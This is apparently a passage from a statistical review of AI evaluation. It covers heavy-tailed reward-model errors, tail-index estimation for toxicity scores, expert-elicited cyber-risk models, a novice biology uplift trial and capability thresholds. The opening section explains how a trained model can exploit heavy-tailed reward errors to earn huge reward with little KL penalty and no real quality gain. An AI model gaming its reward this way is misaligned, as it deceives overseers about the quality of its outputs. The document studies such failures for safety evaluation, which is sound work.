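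*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models, which predict how people would rate a response and which developers use to train language models. A reward is the response's true quality plus an error. To stop training from exploiting the errors, developers penalize the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The paper proves that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty, without any gain in true quality.

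The proof moves a small probability, 1/t, onto responses with rewards above t, which raises the average reward by about 1. The KL divergence is then about (1/t) · ln(1/(t·S(t))), where S(t) is the share of the original model's responses with rewards above t. If S(t) = t⁻³, the divergence is 0.014 at t = 1,000 and keeps shrinking as t grows. If S(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the divergence is 0.99 at the same t and approaches 1. Kwa and colleagues also trained a small model with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", and it produced text full of "the", with rewards above a billion.

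Real reward models looked safer. The researchers examined the rewards because the errors are not observable. Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 responses from a chat model. The distribution of its rewards for 30,000 random token strings was ambiguous, with one outlier and a tail index of about 0.20 by the Hill estimator. This estimator averages the logarithm of the ratio of each of the highest scores to the threshold, so it gives a positive number even when the true index is zero or negative.

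The index alone does not determine whether selecting for high reward backfires. A log-normal distribution has an index of 0 but counts as heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. Selection can backfire even with normal tails if the rewards of wrong answers spread more widely than those of correct ones, according to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026). Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 compared with 1.25 for wrong answers. By the paper's approximation, the best wrong answer reaches the score of the best correct one at about 3,000 samples.

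A positive index can also be too small to matter in practice. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated picking the highest-reward candidate out of up to 512. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen candidate's true quality eventually fell if the error index was 1/6 or more, but kept rising if it was 1/30. An index of 0.1 was borderline.

### Five checks fixed in advance

Zhou tested four open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each model wrote one completion for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text openings. The classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. Zhou hypothesized that two models could have practically the same mean and CVaR but different tail indices, which goes beyond what either earlier paper claimed.

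Before the full runs, Zhou set five conditions that a pair of models had to meet:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Similar average | The 95% interval for the difference in means lies within ±0.10 on the log-odds scale |
| Similar CVaR | The same for the worst 10% of responses, within ±0.20 |
| Sample size | At least 500 exceedances for each model |
| Fit | The Anderson–Darling test does not reject the Pareto distribution for either model (p > 0.05) |
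| Stability | Neither model's index changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves two percentage points up or down |

A pair that met all five checks would count as a positive result only if the two indices differed by more than 0.10 and their 95% intervals did not overlap. The first two checks require evidence that the models are similar. If Zhou had required only a lack of significant difference, pairs with small samples would have passed easily.

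### A pilot difference that disappeared

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to Qwen's internal representation of the input. The tail index rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 at a moderate noise level. With 30,000 prompts, it rose from 0.907 to 0.916.

The pilot's threshold was the 95th percentile, which left only 100 scores for each fit. For n exceedances and an index ξ above −1/2, the standard error of the estimated index is about (1 + ξ)/√n. The two pilot estimates therefore have standard errors of 0.17 and 0.20, and their difference has a standard error of 0.26. Chance alone would produce a difference of 0.28 or more about a quarter of the time. The 95% intervals, 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33, also overlapped widely, so they would have given an evaluator little reason to believe in the effect.

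The Anderson–Darling test nevertheless did not reject the Pareto distribution at any of the four noise levels, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86. With only 100 scores, Pareto distributions with very different indices can fit the same data.

The same formula gives the sample size that a comparison needs. For two models with n exceedances each, the difference between their indices has a standard error of (1 + ξ)√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

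n ≥ 2 × 2.80² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ².

With ξ near 0, detecting a difference of Δ = 0.10 takes about 1,570 exceedances per model, or 31,400 prompts if 5% of the scores exceed the threshold. Zhou's 30,000 prompts give about 1,500 exceedances, slightly fewer than needed. Halving the difference to 0.05 quadruples the requirement to about 6,280. The requirement also grows with ξ. At 0.9, the value Zhou found for Qwen, detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 5,700 exceedances, or 113,000 prompts.

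Zhou's rule for a positive result is stricter than this calculation assumes. In simulations with exact Pareto data, the rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials with 1,500 exceedances, but it detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. This is unavoidable because the rule requires an estimate above 0.10, and about half of all estimates fall below the true value. When there was no difference, the rule gave a positive result in at most 4% of trials.

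### Scores squeezed against 1

In the full runs with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the four models' indices were between 0.91 and 1.21, which would make the tails extremely heavy. The average exceedance of a Pareto distribution is σ/(1 − ξ) when the index ξ is below 1, and infinite otherwise. Mistral-Nemo's index of 1.21 therefore cannot describe the end of the tail, because no toxicity probability exceeds 1. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit for three of the four models. When Zhou raised the threshold to the 99th percentile, Mistral-Nemo's index fell to −1.01.

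Zhou attributes both readings to the upper limit, but the accompanying proof explains only the one near −1. An index of −1 corresponds to a uniform distribution between the threshold and a fixed upper endpoint. Many of Mistral-Nemo's scores above the 99th percentile were close to the limit, with 14% above 0.9 and 9% above 0.95.

The high readings probably come from the low end of the scale. Most completions had tiny scores, and the average in the pilot was about 0.003. When a probability p is small, its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are close to ln p. If the log-odds have an exponential tail with scale 1, the share of completions above p is therefore proportional to 1/p, a power law with an index of 1. The power law holds from, say, 0.01 to 0.1 but breaks down as p approaches 1. A fit that starts at a low score mostly reflects the power law, while one that starts higher reflects the upper limit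 of 1.

Zhou then converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and refitted the distribution above the 99th percentile. The indices fell to between −0.18 and 0.00, and all four models passed the fit test. Zhou concludes that the true tails are light. But Zhou changed the threshold along with the scale, and only about 300 scores per model exceed the 99th percentile. That is below Zhou's own minimum of 500, and the small sample makes the fit test easier to pass.

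The log-odds scale also makes an index near 0 hard to avoid. Suppose the density of scores p near 1 is proportional to (1 − p)^(b−1), as in a beta distribution. Since 1 − p is close to e⁻ˣ when the log-odds x are large, the share of scores with log-odds above x falls like e^(−bx). This exponential tail has an index of 0 for any b. Two models whose scores crowd near 1 to very different degrees would then have the same index but differ in the scale of the tail.

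Another transformation keeps this difference in the index. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) converts rewards r between 0 and 1 to 1/(1 − r), which has an index of 1/b under the same assumption, and then applies the Hill estimator. The same scores can therefore have a heavy tail on one scale and a light tail on another. The choice of scale should depend on which one best matches actual harm.

No transformation of the scores can restore distinctions that the classifier did not make. Detoxify gave scores between 0.995 and 0.998 to a line about a live-streamed murder, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument with a driver. The tail of these scores reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, which is a poor guide to how much harm the text could do.

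### One threshold in five

Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the log-odds scale at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. The only positive result was for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B at the 97th percentile, where their indices differed by 0.139, their intervals did not overlap, and the pair met every requirement except stability. This difference is about three standard errors, which would be convincing in a single planned comparison but is less so as the best of 30, even though the 30 are not independent.

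Zhou rejected the result because Qwen's index was unstable, and says that the index at both the 95th and the 99th percentile differed by more than 0.05 from its value at the 97th. But the published values are 0.008 at the 97th percentile and −0.004 at the 99th, so only the 95th could have differed by that much. At the 99th percentile, Qwen's index was still 0.095 higher than Llama-3.1-8B's. This difference was no longer significant, but only a third as many scores exceeded the threshold as at the 97th percentile.

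Zhou also points out that Qwen's index had a standard deviation of 0.168 across a wider scan of thresholds. But the scan started at the 70th percentile, where the Pareto formula may not hold, so part of that variation may come from thresholds that were too low.

The stability check is also noisy. Even if both models' tails followed a Pareto distribution exactly, the standard-error formula implies that at least one would fail the check at the 97th percentile by chance about half the time. Agreement between thresholds is not strong evidence either, because the estimates share data. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) warns that this overlap makes such comparisons hard to interpret, and that a stable index does not show that the distribution fits. Zhou was right not to count the result as a discovery. A new set of prompts, with the threshold fixed in advance, would better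 test whether the difference is real.

### A scorer without an upper limit

Zhou also scored the same completions by their average negative log-probability per token under Qwen2.5-3B, so the score has no upper limit and is higher for more improbable text. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the Pareto distribution for every model at all three thresholds, with p-values of 0.02 or less.

Without the fit test, these scores would have led to the most striking false finding, that the two models' tails differ in shape. At the 95th percentile, the index was −0.35 for Qwen and 0.13 for Mistral-Nemo, and the 95% intervals were far apart. The models' average scores also differed, perhaps partly because Qwen was judging its own text.

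The fit was probably poor because the highest scores came from several unrelated kinds of text. Zhou's examples include JavaScript code in the middle of a sentence, a leftover end marker and a list of odd formatting instructions. Such a mixture need not follow a single Pareto distribution at any threshold the data can reach. Zhou did not test this explanation beyond looking at examples.

### One comparable pair

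For the final comparison, Zhou used the log-odds scale and the 99th percentile, the only threshold at which all four models passed the fit test. Zhou made this choice after seeing the data; the original plan was to use raw probabilities and the 95th percentile. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough in both mean and CVaR to compare. Their difference of 0.095 fell just short of the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Doubling the tolerances made three pairs comparable, but none gave a positive result.

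This is weak evidence that the indices are the same. With 300 exceedances per model, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Zhou therefore concludes only that the study failed to detect a difference in the one available pair. The study also used only one set of prompts and never applied the checks to real data in which the tail index was known to differ. Zhou acknowledges that switching scales and then choosing a new threshold could produce a false positive elsewhere, although it worked against a positive result here.

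Zhou recommends Nitsure and colleagues' approach for toxicity scores like these, where the tail index added nothing to CVaR. The CVaR of the worst 10% is an average of 3,000 observed scores and needs no assumption about the tail. For much rarer outcomes, the evaluator has to extrapolate. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) gives the formula

CVaR ≈ q + (σ + ξ(q − u))/(1 − ξ),

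where q is the score at which the worst cases begin. Qwen's 95% interval for the index at the 99th percentile was −0.13 to 0.11. For the worst 1 in 100,000 responses, and with the scale σ held fixed, the lower end puts CVaR 4.9 scale units above the threshold and the upper end puts it 12.7 units above.

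## From benchmark scores to risk estimates and safety thresholds

A toxicity score, a pass rate or a time horizon is not yet an estimate of harm. To get one, an evaluator has to work out what the score implies about a model's capabilities, how much those capabilities help someone carry out a harmful project, and how much damage a successful project does. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to do this, developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. For one type of cyberattack, the expected annual harm is

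H = N · A · P · D,

where N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and D the average damage from a success. With 100 attackers, 20 attempts each, a 5% chance of success and $1 million in damage, H is $100 million. An AI model that raised each factor by only 20% would roughly double the harm, because 1.2⁴ is 2.07.

Hardly any data connect benchmark scores to these factors, so SaferAI relies on experts' estimates. Every link in the chain needs an assumption about how the uncertain quantity is distributed:

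| Link | Quantity needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Score to capability | Hardest benchmark task the model reliably solves | No spread: the model solves all easier tasks and fails most harder ones |
| Capability to successful attack | Probability of success at each step | A beta distribution for each expert's uncertainty |
| Successful attack to annual harm | Attackers, attempts and damage per attack | A PERT distribution (a stretched beta) for each expert's uncertainty |
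| Single experts to the panel | Total annual harm | An equal-weight mixture of the experts |

### Five experts and one benchmark

SaferAI first tried the approach on a single probability. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware in a large company after a successful phishing attack. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the experts estimated the chance if that task were the hardest the group's AI model could solve. The study measured a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve it.

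Nine experts took part, in two groups that held separate discussions. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, and two others left halfway through. The final estimates were:

| Hardest task solved | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
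| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development involves many messy, connected problems that isolated exercises don't test. Consulting more experts would not settle this disagreement, because it concerns what the benchmark measures.

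In the pilot, Murray and colleagues conclude that models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. None of the experts' five final answers for the hardest task falls between 40% and 65%. The answers have a mean of 58% and a standard deviation of 19 points. A single beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation puts 55% of its probability between 38% and 70%, where none of the answers lies. The answers are also not independent, because members of each group had discussed every task together.

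The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers with a Bayesian method, but the paper does not state which distribution the method assumes and reports no sensitivity analysis. A simple sensitivity analysis would be to use each group's answers alone. Group A's average for the hardest task is 2.9 times the 25% baseline, while Group B's is 1.5 times. This difference probably matters more than any choice of curve.

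### Distributions fitted to expert answers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presented the full method in December 2025. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplied the steps' probabilities of success, each conditional on success at the step before. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates in the role of five invented experts, and a human expert checked for implausible figures.

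The main results treat the AI model's capability as known. On BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities, the best agent at the time had solved five tasks (12.5%). If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 5.5% to 26%, so an equally good agent could plausibly have solved as few as two tasks or as many as ten. The method allows a distribution over capability levels, but the main results use a single level for each of their two settings, current capability and a fully solved benchmark. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that AI models don't all solve tasks in the same order.

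For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The researchers treat the best guess as the mode, the most likely value, and fit a beta distribution if the factor is a probability. For other quantities they use a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b. If the mode is m, the mean is

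(a + 4m + b) / 6.

This condition makes the two shape parameters of the beta add up to 6, which limits how skewed the distribution can be. If the minimum is at least zero, the 95th percentile is never more than about 3.5 times the median. A PERT distribution therefore can't represent the belief of an expert who thinks the average damage per attack is equally likely to be above or below $1 million and has a 5% chance of exceeding $10 million.

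Even where a PERT distribution fits, its upper tail may be too thin. The most skewed PERT distribution has its mode at the minimum. With a minimum of zero and a maximum of $10 million, its median is $1.29 million, its mean is $1.67 million and its 95th percentile is $4.51 million. A log-normal distribution with the same median and 95th percentile has a similar mean, $1.73 million. But it gives a 1.0% chance of a value above $7.5 million, compared with 0.1% under the PERT distribution, and a 0.35% chance of a value above $10 million, which is impossible under the PERT distribution.

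These distributions describe uncertainty about averages, but the damage from individual attacks varies far more. Murray and colleagues expect that damage to have a fat tail, in which rare catastrophes account for much of the average. They doubt that experts can allow for this intuitively and suggest modelling the tail separately. They also note that decision-makers may want the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, rather than the expected harm.

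The shape of a distribution can decide whether AI appears to raise or lower risk. The best AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude mentioned in its explanations that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But it also often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowers the mean. For example, a baseline with a mode of 1 and a range from 0 to 20 has a PERT mean of 4. If the estimate with AI has a mode of 1.2 and a range from 0.5 to 3, its mean is 1.4, a fall of 65% even though the best guess has risen by 20%.

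### Combining the experts by simulation

To estimate total harm, the simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Suppose there are two experts, and one's estimate of each of the four factors is twice the other's, making the total 16 times as high. If we ignore the uncertainty within each expert's answers, half the draws give the low total and half the high one, so the mean is 8.5 times the low total. If the simulation instead picked an expert separately for each factor, the mean would be about 5.1 (1.5⁴) times the low total, and only one draw in 16 would give the highest total.

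Keeping each expert's answers together preserves the disagreement between experts. Within one expert's answers, however, the benchmark score is the only link between factors. The simulation does not account for an expert's estimates being too low at every step for the same reason, such as underestimating how well attackers use AI.

For ransomware attacks on small companies, the mean total risk based on the human experts' estimates was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values. Murray and colleagues measure uplift, the increase in risk due to AI, as a ratio of means, which here depends heavily on the upper tail. Claude's probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the uplift in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the uplift based on Claude's.

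The report includes a sensitivity analysis using Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of total risk changes when one factor becomes known. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty. The analysis keeps the fitted distribution families fixed, and the main text has no repeat of the calculation with another family, such as a log-normal distribution for damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but consider them useful for comparing risks. The two scenarios in which AI seemed to lower the risk are a reason to treat the comparisons with care too.

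### A laboratory trial with nine successes

An experiment can measure the link from capability to success directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models without safety classifiers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet.

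The primary endpoint was success at the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people (5.2%) succeeded with language models and five (6.6%) without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models reducing the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. The first figure also shows how much dependence between steps matters. The assumed success rates for the three tasks were 53%, 58.5% and 42%, which multiply to 13.0%, but a correlation of 0.4 between success at cell culture and at virus production raises this to 18.8%, because the same people tend to succeed at both. The actual rate without language models was about a third of the planned rate, which left the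 trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### What the Bayesian model adds

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. In the usual form of such a model, the log-odds that participant i succeeds at task j are

aⱼ + bⱼxᵢ + uᵢ,

where aⱼ reflects how easy the task is, uᵢ is the participant's skill, and xᵢ is 1 for people with language models and 0 for the others. This is the Rasch model plus an effect of AI, bⱼ, which can differ between tasks. The effects come from a common distribution, normally a bell curve, so results on one task influence the estimates for the rest. At cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, and this pulls up the estimated effect on tasks that few people finished.

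The model's estimated success ratio for the three core tasks together is 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical new task of this kind, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. The raw counts happen to give the same upper limit, 2.62, but their interval describes success at all three core tasks rather than at one hypothetical task.

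On a logarithmic scale, the model's interval for the core tasks is about half as wide as the raw one, a reduction that would otherwise require nearly four times as many participants. This extra precision depends on assuming that the effect of AI on pipetting or cell culture is informative about its effect on cloning. The chat logs give some reason to doubt this, because participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the language models often produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning. Five tasks are also too few to estimate well how much the effect varies between tasks, so the estimate for a new task depends partly on the prior. The formula above also doesn't account for participants choosing which tasks to attempt, or for their having to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production.

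Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model, with and without the common distribution and individual skill. The overall estimates were broadly similar, but those for single tasks differed. They chose the final version by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests predictions only for tasks already in the trial, so it doesn't test the figure of 1.42 for a task outside the trial.

They also fitted a model to partial progress and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step. The exception was the final step of cloning. But the model assumes that AI changes the odds by the same factor at every step of a task. If AI mostly helps people get started, an effect averaged over all steps will overstate how much it helps them finish.

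### When the choice of model changes the decision

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if there is more than a 25% chance that AI raises novices' success rate by at least half. Treating the success ratio as log-normal lets us calculate such probabilities from the trial's intervals. For the hierarchical model, this method gives probabilities that AI helps that are within one percentage point of the published ones. For the raw counts, the method also requires a flat prior on the logarithm of the ratio, and with nine successes it is only a rough approximation.

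| AI multiplies success by at least | Raw counts, core tasks | Hierarchical model, core tasks | Hierarchical model, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15% | 30% | 41% |
| 2 | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The raw counts would not trigger the safeguards, but either estimate from the hierarchical model would. Under a stricter rule, such as acting on a 1% chance of a threefold increase, only the raw counts would trigger them. The hierarchical model's higher estimate raises the chance of a moderate effect, while its narrower interval lowers the chance of a large one. The developer would also need to consider how much has changed since the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

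Most AI companies set thresholds on capabilities instead. If a model does well enough on certain tests, the company applies certain safeguards. In the pilot paper, Murray and colleagues discuss the system card for o1, the safety report OpenAI published with that model. OpenAI rated o1 as riskier than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and reported many separate measurements of biological capability, but did not translate them into a risk of real-world harm. Readers therefore cannot check whether another reasonable risk model would have led to a different rating.

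Murray and colleagues argue for setting thresholds on the risk itself, as aviation does. US rules require failures that prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure rule described earlier, showing this from flight records alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Checking a limit this strict therefore has to rely partly on a model, and checking a limit on AI catastrophes would depend just as much on the assumed distributions.

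### Safe and dangerous models with overlapping scores

A capability threshold depends on an assumed distribution too, because the scores of safe and dangerous models can overlap. Suppose that models below some danger level score 0.40 on average on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across models. A developer restricts any model that scores above a cutoff. If the dangerous models' scores are normal with a mean of 0.70 and the same standard deviation, the error rates are:

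| Cutoff | Safe models restricted, normal | Safe models restricted, log-normal | Ratio | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10.6% | 11.0% | 1.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.55 | 3.0% | 4.4% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.6 | 10.6% |
| 0.65 | 0.09% | 0.54% | 6 | 26.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.009% | 0.17% | 20 | 50.0% |

Raising the cutoff restricts fewer safe models but misses more dangerous ones. If the developer is willing to restrict 1 safe model in 1,000, the normal curve puts the cutoff at 0.647 and the log-normal at 0.723. The higher cutoff would miss 61% of dangerous models, and the lower one 25%. The shape of the dangerous models' distribution matters less here, since most cutoffs in the table are not far into its tail. With a log-normal curve for those models too, a cutoff of 0.60 would miss 9.7% of them instead of 10.6%.

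The developer is unlikely to have enough data to choose between the curves. The log-normal distribution has a skewness of 0.61 and the normal has none, but skewness estimated from 30 models has a standard error of about 0.4. Detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 130 unrelated models. A new model's own score is also uncertain. If it solves 23 of 40 tasks, its score is 0.575 and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.42 to 0.71, which includes every cutoff in the table.

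The choice of curve matters much less if the developer weighs the two kinds of error against each other instead of fixing one of them at a very low rate. Let π be the share of models that are dangerous and L the cost of missing one, relative to the cost of restricting a safe model. The expected cost is lowest at the cutoff c where

f_D(c) / f_S(c) = (1 − π) / (πL),

with f_D and f_S the densities of scores for dangerous and safe models. If one model in ten is dangerous and missing it costs ten times as much as restricting a safe one, the right-hand side is 0.9. The best cutoff is then about 0.55 under both curves, because the two densities for safe models are almost equal there.
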